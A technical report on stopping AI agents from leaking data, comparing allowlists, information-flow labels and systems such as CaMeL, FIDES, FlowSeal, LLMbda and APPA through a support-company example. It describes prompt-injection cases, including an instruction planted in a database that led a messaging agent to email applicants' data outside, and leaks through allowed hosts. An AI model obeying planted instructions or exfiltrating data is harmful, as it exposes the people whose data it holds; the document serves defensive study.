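Lockdown Mode removes part of ChatGPT's connection to the outside world. The reference to cached pages suggests that users can still read stored copies of websites, which may be out of date. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledges that the setting reduces functionality and recommends it only for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. A flaw in it came to light in November 2026, so even those users shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

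By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, blocks network access for the commands it runs. In the cloud version, a developer can turn on internet access for a project and list the permitted domains. On employees' computers, administrators can set similar rules in a configuration file.

While the block is in place, Codex can't download a missing package, copy a repository from GitHub or retrieve a file from another site. Developers permit the shared hosts PromptArmor warns about so that agents can do these things. A developer can avoid most of these problems by installing packages and copying repositories before the agent starts, so it can work with local files.

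A block enforced by a vendor needs the same tests as a company's own list, as a flaw in the cloud hosting company Vercel's filtering showed in October 2026.

### Whether refusals train people to click through

Stricter lists produce more warnings, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. OpenAI gave this problem as a reason for its public-index check. A looser list that triggers a warning for an employee once a month might therefore give better protection than a strict one that triggers ten a day.

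This objection assumes that each refusal becomes a question for a human. Environment Steering returns refusals to the agent, which can often correct the call by itself. In the paper's test of different responses, most runs broke a rule at least once before finishing. Those runs contained planted attacks, so ordinary work would cause fewer refusals. But a person who had to answer every refusal in the test would have faced the stream of questions that OpenAI describes.

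The incidents above also weigh against a looser list. In EchoLeak, CamoLeak and ForcedLeak, data leaked through an allowed entry that was broader than the people who wrote it realised, so the software gave no warning for anyone to dismiss. These cases don't measure how often tired employees approve bad requests, but they show that permitting more hosts in order to avoid warnings can also let data leak.

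At the support company, employees shouldn't be able to add a destination from a pop-up window. If the agent can't correct a refused call, the call should go to an administrator who can look up the destination. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and one in 100 needs a new destination, the administrator gets two refused calls a day and has time to investigate both. If one in five does, the administrator gets 40 and will start approving them without reading them. In that case, the company should find out which legitimate destinations are missing from the list and add them as narrow entries.

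## Letting the rule depend on the data being sent

An allowlist permits or blocks a call regardless of the data it contains. Once the support company has approved the document service, the agent can send it a product manual or a customer's complaint, even if the company would let only the manual go on to a translation provider. To treat the two differently, the runtime needs a record of who may receive each piece of data. The usual method is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data, carries the label along as the data moves, and checks it wherever the data could leave.

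### Labels as sets of recipients

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the standard model of secure information flow in 1976. In it, processes move information between objects, such as files and variables, and each object has a security class. A relation defines which classes of information may flow into which others. The classes form a lattice, which here means that for any two classes there is a least strict class that is at least as strict as both. An operator combines the two classes to give this class, which is assigned to data derived from both.

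*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the common version with two classes, public and secret. It is too coarse for the support company, which may trust one subcontractor with customer data but not another. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe labels that are sets of permitted readers. If L(x) is the set for x, anything derived from both x and y gets

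L(x, y) = L(x) ∩ L(y).

Suppose the record of account 4417 may go to the company, its mail provider, the document service and the image host, but an engineer's note may go only to the company and the mail provider. A summary that draws on both has the same limit as the note, because any other recipient might learn what the note contains. Public data may go to anyone, so adding a public web page to the summary doesn't change who may receive it.

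Tracking trust requires a second label, the set of people who could have written the data. These sets grow when data is combined. A summary of the account record and a web page could contain text from the company or from the page's author, so its set of possible writers is the union of the two. The company needs both labels, because the readers' set limits where data may go and the writers' set shows whether a stranger could have influenced a call.

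### A rule that counts onward calls

Costa and colleagues let a tool send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. For an email the readers are the recipients, and for a group chat they are the members. A call to make_report names no readers, but the company has already worked out who they are. They are the tool's reachable set R(t), which includes the destinations of calls made in turn. The rule for a tool t with arguments a₁ to aₙ then becomes

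allow t(a₁, …, aₙ) only if R(t) ⊆ L(a₁) ∩ … ∩ L(aₙ),

where ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second. For the Munich request, the arguments of make_report come from the account record.

- L(arguments) = {company, mail provider, document service, image host}
- R(make_report) = {document service, translation provider, image host}

The translation provider is in the second set but not the first, so the runtime refuses the call. If the company turns translation off and has the model write the summary in German, R(make_report) shrinks to the document service and the image host. Both are in the first set, so the runtime allows the call. If the agent had also used the engineer's note, the runtime would still refuse, because neither firm may receive the note.

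The rule assumes that every argument can reach every destination. If the company had reliable evidence that the service sends only the text to the translator and only the chart to the image host, it could check each argument against the smaller set of destinations that argument can reach. If R(t) contains an "unknown" entry, only public data passes.

Costa and colleagues normally check only tool calls and treat queries to the model as harmless, but they note that the check can also cover queries. If a company's model runs on the model developer's servers, the company should check queries too and add the developer to the labels of any data the developer may receive. The examples below assume that the support company runs its own models.

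### Labelling what comes back

The runtime can label a summary when it has tracked the inputs the model used, but not a file that comes back from another firm's server. The document service might have changed only the layout, or it might have added a paragraph from a report that the company stored there last month, and the file alone doesn't show which.

Costa and colleagues assume that a result contains everything the tool could have used. In terms of readers, this gives

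L(result) = L(arguments) ∩ L(decision to call) ∩ L(everything the tool may read).

The middle term covers the case where private data led the model to make the call. In the Munich request, the last term makes the rule too strict. If the company also keeps payroll reports with the document service, and only the company and the service may read them, the finished summary gets the label {company, document service}. That label excludes the mail provider, so the runtime blocks a harmless summary from being emailed to the account's manager.

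The company can avoid this by opening a separate account with the document service that holds only support files. Then make_report can't read the payroll reports, as long as the service keeps its customers' accounts apart. Repeating such cautious labelling many times leads to label creep, where strict labels spread until they block ordinary work.

The rule also covers anything the tool may write to. After the call, the document service may hold a copy of the summary. If another of the company's agents later fetches files from that account, those files must carry the label of account 4417, or that agent could leak the summary.

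Tool results can also carry labels. Costa and colleagues add a metadata field to tool results so that each part of a record can have its own label, and in their tests they wrote tool wrappers to fill it in. A wrapper for read_account could, for example, list the search provider as an allowed recipient of the error code but not of the complaint. If an outside firm's server supplies the labels, the company should let those labels remove recipients but never add any. Otherwise a compromised server could mark customer data as public.

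### A plan written before any data arrives

Researchers have built several systems around such labels, and they differ mainly in how much the planning model may read. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives it the least. It builds on a proposal by Willison to split the work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

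1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its Sources, where it came from, and its Readers, who may read it.
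5. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny with a reason.

For the Munich request, the privileged model might write this:

```
account = read_account("4417")
notes = ""
if account.error_code:
    notes = web_search(account.error_code)
summary = quarantined_model(
    "Summarise in the manager's language", account, notes)
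report = make_report(summary, account.usage)
send_email(account.manager_email, report)
```

The company could write the rule for onward calls as a policy function that looks up R(t) in its call graph. With translation switched off and a separate account at the document service, the checks give the following results.

| Call | Who may receive the data | Where it can go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
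| web_search | The four recipients of the record, plus the search provider | Search provider | Allow |
| make_report | The four recipients of the record | Document service, image host | Allow |
| send_email | The four recipients of the record | Mail provider, the manager at the company | Allow |

If translation were on, the second line would be a refusal. CaMeL can then ask the user to confirm the call, according to *PolicySniff* (2026). The confirmation request should name the translation provider, because an employee who sees only "make_report" has no reason to decline.

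The privileged model wrote this program without reading the record, so it had to foresee that there might be an error code and that the manager might not read English. It also had to know the names of the record's fields. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before such programs worked reasonably well. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a looser variant in which the model writes one line per turn and stores each result in a variable.

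A stranger's web page can't add a step to the program, but it can distort the values the program uses. For example, if the program took the recipient's address from a web page, the page's author could choose who gets the report, so CaMeL needs the tags as well as the two models. The Sources tag would show that the address came from the web, and a policy could refuse it.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it can refuse make_report only after the search and the summary have run. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program starts. It turns the program into a diagram of possible steps and tests the diagram against rules such as "never message an untrusted recipient". If a rule fails, the privileged model receives the offending path and tries to repair the program. Rules that depend on the exact set of readers can still be checked only while the program runs.

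### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which treats such messages as requests from its user. The messaging agent wrote a new program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

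The researchers fixed this by splitting each handover into an instruction and a set of labelled variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the variables. The labels stay attached to the variables, so a rule about who may read the data can apply on both sides of the handover. But the tests used no such rules and measured only whether an attacker could take over an agent's program.

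The support company can use this method for sub-agents on its own runtime. An outside firm's sub-agent may ignore the labels, so the company should treat it like any other outside tool, giving it a reachable set and putting a cautious label on whatever it returns.

### Hiding restricted values from the model

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time like an ordinary agent. It can therefore react to what it finds, which a fixed program can do only where its author foresaw the case. To keep restricted data out of the conversation, the runtime stores it in variables and shows the model only their names. In the Munich request, it could work like this:

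1. The employee's request starts the conversation, which at this point is public and trusted.
2. The model calls read_account. The record has a stricter label than the conversation, so the runtime stores its fields and returns names such as #read_account_0.complaint.
3. The model needs to know whether the record has an error code. It puts a yes-or-no question to an isolated model that has no tools, then reads the answer.
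4. The model calls web_search with the name of the error-code variable. The runtime puts in the real code, checks its label and runs the search. The results come from strangers, so they go into another variable.
5. The isolated model writes the German summary into a new variable, which gets the combined label of everything it used.
6. The model passes the summary's name to make_report. The runtime compares the label with R(make_report) and refuses the call if translation is on.
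7. The model calls send_email with the names of the manager's address and the finished report.

The planning model never reads the web page, so text on the page can't make it send an extra email. The page can still influence the summary. Costa and colleagues allow for this by setting a separate condition for each argument: the recipient must come from a trusted source, while the body may contain text from the web. Checking only who may read the data would limit who could receive it, but would not stop an attacker from influencing the call.

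At step 3, a yes-or-no answer about private data enters the conversation. FIDES can label a value by how much information it could carry, distinguishing a yes or no from a choice from a fixed list and from free text. A policy can then accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. This seems reasonable for one question, but repeated answers can together reveal much more, just as repeated choices among permitted links can.

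The paper's tests covered only part of the design. They omitted the restricted answers and hid only untrusted data, relying on checks at the tool calls to stop private data from being sent out. The steps above follow the published algorithm, which also hides private data.

### Asking the owner when a call is about to leave

With FlowSeal, the model plans and reads records as usual, and a program called an interceptor checks each tool call before it is sent. Shim, Karim and colleagues designed FlowSeal for personal assistants that hold other people's secrets (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026). Before the agent starts, the company registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the parties who may receive it. For the complaint on account 4417, the owner would be the customer.

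1. When the agent reads data, the interceptor compares the reply with the registered records and notes which ones the agent has now received.
2. When the agent writes or shares something, the interceptor extracts the content and the destination from the call.
3. A trusted destination gets the data, and a blacklisted one doesn't. An unknown destination gets it if it already has permission for all the records involved.
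4. Otherwise, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked".
5. After a "blocked", the agent can rewrite the text without the protected data or ask for access. The owner then receives a request that names the records, the destination and the purpose, and an approval covers only those records.

The separate model never reads the conversation, so an attacker can't persuade it with false claims of urgency or prior consent. It also runs whenever needed, even if the agent fails to detect that it is about to share private data.

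Transitive calls cause two problems for this design. First, unlike send_email, make_report has no argument that names a destination. If the interceptor filled in "document service", the customer might consent without hearing about the translation provider. The company should attach R(make_report) to the tool and list every member of that set in the consent request. Second, the published algorithm runs any call that isn't on its lists of reading, writing, sharing and privacy functions. If the company forgot to list make_report as a sharing function, the tool would send the complaint without a check. A safer version would refuse unlisted tools.

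In FIDES, ordinary code checks the policy before every tool call, and the model only proposes calls. Shim and colleagues misdescribe FIDES when they argue that it is open to their attacks because it leaves enforcement to the model. FlowSeal relies more on a model for enforcement, because a model decides whether a text reveals a protected record.

| System | What the planning model reads | What can follow a refusal |
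|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The request and the tool descriptions | A question to the user, or a new program |
| FIDES | Also public, trusted results and any values it chooses to inspect | The model tries another step |
| FlowSeal | Everything the tools return | A rewritten text, or a request to the owner |

CaMeL or FIDES suits the support company better because the company's agent does similar tasks all day and the right recipients rarely depend on what a customer prefers at the time. FlowSeal makes more sense when only the owner can judge whether a disclosure is appropriate, and asking the company's customers about every German report would soon annoy them.

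### What the labels miss

An agent's choice of action can reveal information that isn't in any argument. This is called an implicit flow. In the program for the Munich request, the search runs only if the record has an error code, so the provider that receives a query learns that the customer has reported a fault. This hardly matters for an error code, but it would matter if the agent looked up debt-collection rules only for customers with overdue bills.

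CaMeL has a strict mode for this, which treats everything inside an "if" as derived from its condition. The search would then need a label that lets the provider learn the condition too. *PolicySniff* notes that the strict mode also covers errors that change later actions, and that CaMeL's programs cannot read a clock, which blocks one way to leak information through timing.

The strict mode still has a gap. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs. If a private balance decides whether a program changes a public variable, leaving the variable unchanged also reveals something about the balance, but the variable is still labeled public. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. One remedy is to stop the program whenever a branch that depends on private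 data would change a public variable.

FIDES doesn't track implicit flows. Costa and colleagues say that tracking them would amount to banning any publicly visible call after the agent has read private data, which would stop most useful work. The support company can instead make the visible calls the same for every account. The agent could look up a random error code when the record has none, or search a copy of the manual on the company's own machines.

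An agent that asks for a salary record and gets "permission denied" has learned that the record exists. It can mention this in a later email, and labels on the data won't stop it, because the email contains nothing from the record. Chinaei's ARM monitor stores each refused call in its graph and links it to the next call, which it then blocks. The link is a guess, because nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model. ARM can therefore block a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal, and miss a leak that comes several calls later.

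Detailed refusals reveal more than short ones. Environment Steering sends back advice that helps an agent correct its call, whereas FlowSeal's checker answers in one word to avoid describing the protected records. A company could give the agent the same message for "not found" and "not allowed" and record the real reason in a log for administrators.

Retries make the problem worse. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker could learn a little from each failed attempt. Their own agent, Randori, repairs its program in an artificial copy of the world that contains no secrets, and runs it on real data only once it works.

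Rewording data doesn't remove its label in CaMeL or FIDES, because a model's output gets the combined label of everything the model received. FlowSeal's final check compares meanings, but Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main failure. Protected facts can also leak through a series of edits or messages that each look harmless.

None of the three systems tracks data after make_report receives it, so the rule can approve a call that it should refuse if R(make_report) is out of date. The rule would also have let through the hidden copies in the Postmark incident.

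### Proofs and their assumptions

Garby and colleagues give the strongest formal guarantee with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which both the conversation with the model and every value have labels. If private data enters the conversation, everything the model then writes, including any program it generates, gets a label at least as strict as the data's.

Their main theorem compares two runs. Take two starting states, s₀ and s₁, that look the same to an observer with clearance m. They could be two versions of account 4417 with different complaints. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q in each case. These can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish, and a run that a failed label check stops counts as unfinished. The theorem states that there is always a single ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

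μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

Suppose the agent sends the message "done" in 60% of runs with the first complaint and 90% with the second, and all other runs stop early. The theorem allows this difference because ω("done") = 0.9 satisfies both conditions. If the agent instead sent the search provider "billing" in 70% of runs with the first complaint and "outage" in 70% with the second, the values of ω would have to add up to at least 1.4, which is impossible. So no LLMbda program can behave this way if the complaint is labelled correctly.

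Private data can affect whether a run finishes but nothing else an outsider sees. This property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Garby and colleagues also bound the leak. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average share of unfinished runs, which is (40% + 10%) / 2 = 25% in the first example. If every run finishes, the two sets must be identical.

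This guarantee covers implicit flows and holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof is computer-checked, as is a proof that the interpreter, the software that runs the agents, follows the language's rules.

An agent sometimes has to treat a stranger's text as trusted, for example when it sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories. LLMbda requires an explicit command for this, called endorse. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, whatever the stranger wrote, but the agent can still act on bad instructions. In the paper's tests, a user told an agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the agent endorsed a forged document and made the payment.

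The other systems offer less, and all of them depend on the tools.

| System | Guarantee | What has to be true of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Private data affects only whether a run finishes | Tools are functions inside the program, with correct labels and checks |
| FIDES | Private data doesn't flow directly to public places, though the choice of calls may reveal something | The company knows everything each tool may read or write |
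| FlowSeal | Protected content doesn't reach an unapproved destination unless the checking model errs | Tools work as intended, and every outgoing call passes through the interceptor |
| CaMeL | No comparable theorem | The company knows which tools' outputs to trust |

The proof for FIDES also assumes the model is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. FlowSeal's guarantee does not cover prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues expect other defences to handle.

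Garby and colleagues name the modelling of tools as a limitation of their work, and it matters most for transitive calls. A document service on another firm's machines runs outside the company's program. The theorem can show that private data affects a call to make_report only as far as the labels allow, but it can't show where the service sends the data next. Knowing that depends on R(make_report) being complete. If it leaves out the translation provider, the proof still holds even though the provider receives the complaint.

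## Handling legitimate calls that a strict rule blocks

Label rules keep private data from firms that shouldn't have it, but they also block some calls that contain no private data. The usual cause is label creep, in which a strict label spreads from one piece of private data to everything the agent does afterwards.

### How one read restricts a whole run

Suppose an employee preparing for a trade fair asks the support agent to check which plan account 4417 has, look up the fair's opening hours and the weather, turn the public product manual into a German PDF, and email the PDF to the organiser. The company's allowlist permits every destination these tasks need. The runtime gives the agent's conversation a single label, the set of parties who may receive everything the model has read so far. The label starts as "anyone".

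| Call | What it would send | Recipient outside the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_account | Account number | None | Allowed, and the label shrinks to the company, mail provider, document service and image host |
| web_search | "trade fair opening hours" | Search provider | Refused |
| web_search | "weather Munich Friday" | Search provider | Refused |
| make_report | Product manual | Translation provider | Refused |
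| send_email | Product manual | Fair organiser | Refused |

The four refused calls contain nothing from the account, but the runtime can't rely on that, because the model wrote each call after reading the record and could have put a detail from it into a search query. Reading more public material doesn't unblock the calls, since each new input can only remove recipients from the allowed set.

If the agent had read the account last, all five calls would have gone through. But the agent can't always choose the order. In the Munich request, it needs the error code from the record before it can search. FIDES partly avoids the problem by keeping the record in variables, but only until the planning model has to read their contents.

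### What the layout of the agents can change

One way to limit label creep is to split the work among several agents, so that reading private data restricts only some of them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model. The simulation generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls depended on the results of others, and divided the calls among five agents.

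Certain calls introduced a strict label. An agent that received the label kept it, and passed it on with its messages. The researchers measured the loss as

loss = restricted calls / all calls,

where a restricted call either introduces the strict label or runs under it. By this measure the trade fair run has a loss of 5/5, or 1/5 if the agent reads the account last.

One comparison measured each layout against an ideal one, in which two agents have a direct link only if one needs the other's results. With four sensitive calls, a star, where all messages go through a coordinator, restricted about 5 percentage points more calls than the ideal, or one extra call in a task of 20. A hierarchy restricted about 4 points more than the ideal and a ring about 3. These layouts restrict more calls because agents that only relay a message still pick up its label.

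A full mesh, which links every pair of agents, did as well as the ideal. However, it needs 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and the company would have to monitor them all. A random layout with seven of the ten possible links came close to the mesh.

Even the ideal layout has a loss of at least 20% when four of 20 calls are sensitive, and any call that uses their results adds to it. No arrangement of agents can avoid this, because the dependency is part of the task. In the Munich request, for example, the report has to contain the complaint, whichever agent writes it.

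The simulation probably overstates the refused work in one respect, because it counts every call under the strict label as lost. Many of those calls, such as an email to the account's manager, would pass a real check. The simulation also has only two labels, no way to loosen them, and random tasks that may not resemble office work. A real model could choose a better order of calls, or read private records it doesn't need.

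More precise tracking can also reduce label creep. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and keeps only their labels. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, this removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real data flow in 3.9% of episodes. A company that needs certainty would have to keep the cautious labels and unblock work in other ways. It should first try changes that leave the labels alone, because loosening a label releases data the rule was meant to protect.

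### Shrink the reachable set

A call fails when its reachable set contains someone outside the label, so the simplest remedy is to remove that recipient. If the company turns translation off and has its own model write the German, as in the Munich request, the trade fair manual goes through. The change also unblocks later tasks, and nobody has to make a decision while the agent works.

This fails when the vendor offers no such setting, or when the setting doesn't work as promised. It also can't help when the purpose of the call is to send data to that recipient. The fair organiser has to get the manual, so the company can't remove the organiser from the set.

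### Send fewer fields

The agent could also read less data. In the example of labels for single fields, the error code could go to the search provider but the complaint could not. If read_account returns only the error code, the search provider stays in the conversation's label and the agent can still search. This requires the tool to return single fields and the runtime to label each one.

Models rarely send a tool only the data it needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, all now old models, on 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained private data that the tool didn't need. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the share to 36% for the best model and 76% for the worst.

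Newer tests support this. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents on simulated business tasks. On the tasks written to include private data, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for task success, yet all of them sent private facts to tools that didn't need them. Disclosure was worst in support tickets, where the agents revealed about half of the facts they should have withheld, compared with about a third in handovers to other teams. The agents often disclosed private facts through free-text fields, and the text argument of make_report is such a field.

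Li and Xu's program sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites the arguments. It deletes optional fields that hold private data and makes other values less precise, for example by replacing a hospital's address with its city. Of the 20 tasks run against simulated services, 16 still worked. The other four were map requests that needed the exact address. Private data that the program doesn't recognise passes through unchanged, and its basic version recognised only about 44% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses.

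Rewriting arguments reduces what an allowed call discloses, but it doesn't unblock a refused call, because the model has already read the full record and its output carries that record's label. To prevent label creep, the company has to trim the data before the agent reads it.

### Read private data in a separate agent

In the trade fair run, a sub-agent could read account 4417 and report the plan directly to the employee. The main agent would never receive the record, so its other four calls would go through. Gregory and colleagues found that grouping the sensitive calls in a few agents lowered the loss in every layout they tested.

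The benefit disappears if the main agent needs the answer, because the sub-agent's reply carries the strict label. The sub-agent could instead finish the private part of the task itself, but in the Munich request that would be nearly everything after the search. More agents also mean more messages to check, and those messages can carry an attacker's text, as they did between the CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

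### Declassify through a fixed check

Some tasks require sending private data, or something derived from it, to a new recipient. The company can declassify it, which means deliberately loosening its label in a controlled way. If the agent's model could do this, an attacker who fooled the model could do it too. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore assigns the job to ordinary trusted code. A model may propose a value, but the code puts it into a standard form, checks it and releases it for one field of one destination. Only narrow values qualify, such as a time interval or an entry from a closed list, and free text is excluded.

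For the Munich request, the check could work like this:

1. The agent asks to search for the error code on account 4417.
2. A program takes the code from the record and confirms that it is one of the 200 codes in the public manual.
3. The program releases the code for the query field of web_search, for this task only.
4. The runtime inserts the code into a fixed query, so the model can't add any words.

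The second step matters because a model that could pick any of the 200 codes could leak other data through its choices, as it could with permitted links. When the program copies the code from the record, the model chooses only whether to search.

A release also needs limits on what happens to the data afterward. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each release that names the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, where the recipient may forward the data and when permission expires. The contract also covers logs and the agent's long-term memory. Anything derived from the release can have tighter terms but never looser ones.

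The researchers released the same short text with and without an enforced contract. Without the contract, 99.9% of the forbidden later uses succeeded, such as forwarding the text or retrieving it after it expired. With the contract, only 0.4% succeeded, and 99.6% of the permitted deliveries still arrived. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because a program that only rewrites text cannot stop later uses. But it shows that deciding what to release and controlling where it goes are separate tasks.

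The contract is binding only where the company's software handles the next step, so the contract for make_report should list everything reachable from that tool as a recipient.

Narrow releases can also leave a task without the data it needs. In 400 cases where the recipient often needed facts derived from private data, unrestricted sharing led to 86.5% task success but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. Contracts lowered exposure to 4.2%, but task success fell to 68.4%.

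*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents Prudentia, a Microsoft agent built on FIDES. Prudentia can ask a person to vouch for untrusted data but has no matching way to declassify private data. The reasoning is that whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, so a person should judge each call. This is convincing for a free-text summary, but the answer for an error code from a public list is the same every time, and a fixed check takes less attention.

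### Planning a way around a refusal

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these remedies in one system. Environment Steering's corrective messages help an agent replace a wrong argument. *APPA* also handles calls that have the right arguments but too strict a label.

Before a call, APPA works out the label that the conversation would have afterwards. This matters for tools that both read and send. In one of the paper's examples, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to outside lawyers. Before the call, the conversation's label is {internal, external}, so a simple check would let the email go out. The ledger's label is {internal}, so APPA checks the recipient against

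{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}

and refuses. The same problem would arise with make_report if the document service added pages from the company's stored files.

Few companies will have labelled every tool before they start. APPA marks the output of an unlabelled tool as "unknown" and lets the agent keep using it. If a later call depends on the missing label, APPA runs a cast, a registered program that assigns one. The company limits how loose that label can be, and APPA refuses the call if no suitable cast exists. APPA can't resolve an "unknown" in a reachable set, which concerns where a tool sends data rather than what it returns, so the company still has to list the members of R(make_report) as the tool's recipients.

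When APPA refuses a call, it searches for steps that would make the call acceptable and offers them to the agent.

| Route | Example for the support company | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Log a legal clearance before emailing a contract | It stays the same |
| Sanitizer | A program removes names and numbers from a complaint | The cleaned copy gets a looser one |
| Cast | A program labels the output of a new tool | A real label replaces "unknown" |
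| Ruling | A manager approves one exact email | It stays the same, and the exception ends with the call |
| Child branch | A temporary copy of the agent reads the record | The main conversation keeps its own |
| Acceptance | The agent reads the record itself | It becomes stricter for the rest of the run |

Every route except acceptance relies on something the company set up beforehand. The model can choose among the routes but can't create new ones. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even a model under an attacker's full control can't obtain an exception that no registered authority had the power to grant. The proof assumes that tool descriptions are accurate and that sanitizers and casts work correctly, so a phone number that a sanitizer fails to remove could still leak.

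The child branch is a more flexible version of the separate agent. It starts with a copy of the conversation and the same label, reads the private or untrusted data, and returns an answer in a format the main agent fixed beforehand. The format allows yes-or-no values, numbers within a range and entries from a closed list, but no free text. For the trade fair, the branch could return one of the company's three plan names. The main conversation keeps its label only if the company has decided that a plan name is harmless. An attacker who controls the branch can still return the wrong plan, and emails the branch has already sent cannot be recalled.

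Branches need software that controls what the model reads, so a gateway alone can't provide them. They seem to be worth the effort. In 20 office scenarios, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with APPA, 35.0% without the suggested routes, and 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded in either reduced version, so removing a feature only reduced how much legitimate work the agent completed. But the researchers designed the scenarios to exercise these features, so ordinary tasks may benefit less.

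### Asking a person

Human approval is a natural last resort because a person can judge cases that nobody anticipated, but it works badly when people have to give it often.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

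Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But other evidence suggests that many people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about coding agents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were among those 80, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

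People without a software background also supervise agents poorly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them.

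The agent therefore has to ask fewer questions before the answers can improve. Label checks help, because the agent needs to ask only about calls that fail them. In Prudentia's tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average over a set of simulated office tasks. Label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. The share of tasks completed stayed about the same.

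A person can also approve data instead of calls. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the employee to vouch for the email once, whereas an ordinary agent would ask about each job. That one decision matters more, because any instruction the employee overlooks in the email would then count as trusted.

### When the real recipient is two hops away

Most prompts describe only the next step. As with CaMeL's confirmations and FlowSeal's consent requests, the company must make sure the prompt also names the translation provider.

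Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem, where the harm lies in earlier steps, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that has a harmless name but that it built from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

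| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

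Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The further gain from the combined statement could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the statement. The researchers suggest showing such chains step by step.

They didn't test onward recipients, but a prompt for make_report can follow the same principles:

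```
make_report will send a customer's complaint outside the company.

When a strict rule blocks a call that may be legitimate, the request for review can show what would be sent, where it would go, and which rule blocked it. For example, an agent might try to send a complaint from account 4417 to a document service, under a rule that customer complaints go only to approved firms. The service passes data to an image host, which is approved, and to a translation provider, which is not approved for customer data. The request would let the reviewer open the complaint, and would cite the vendor's list of subcontractors, confirmed on 3 November, as evidence of where the data goes.

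[Refuse]   [Make the report without translation]   [Approve this call once]
```

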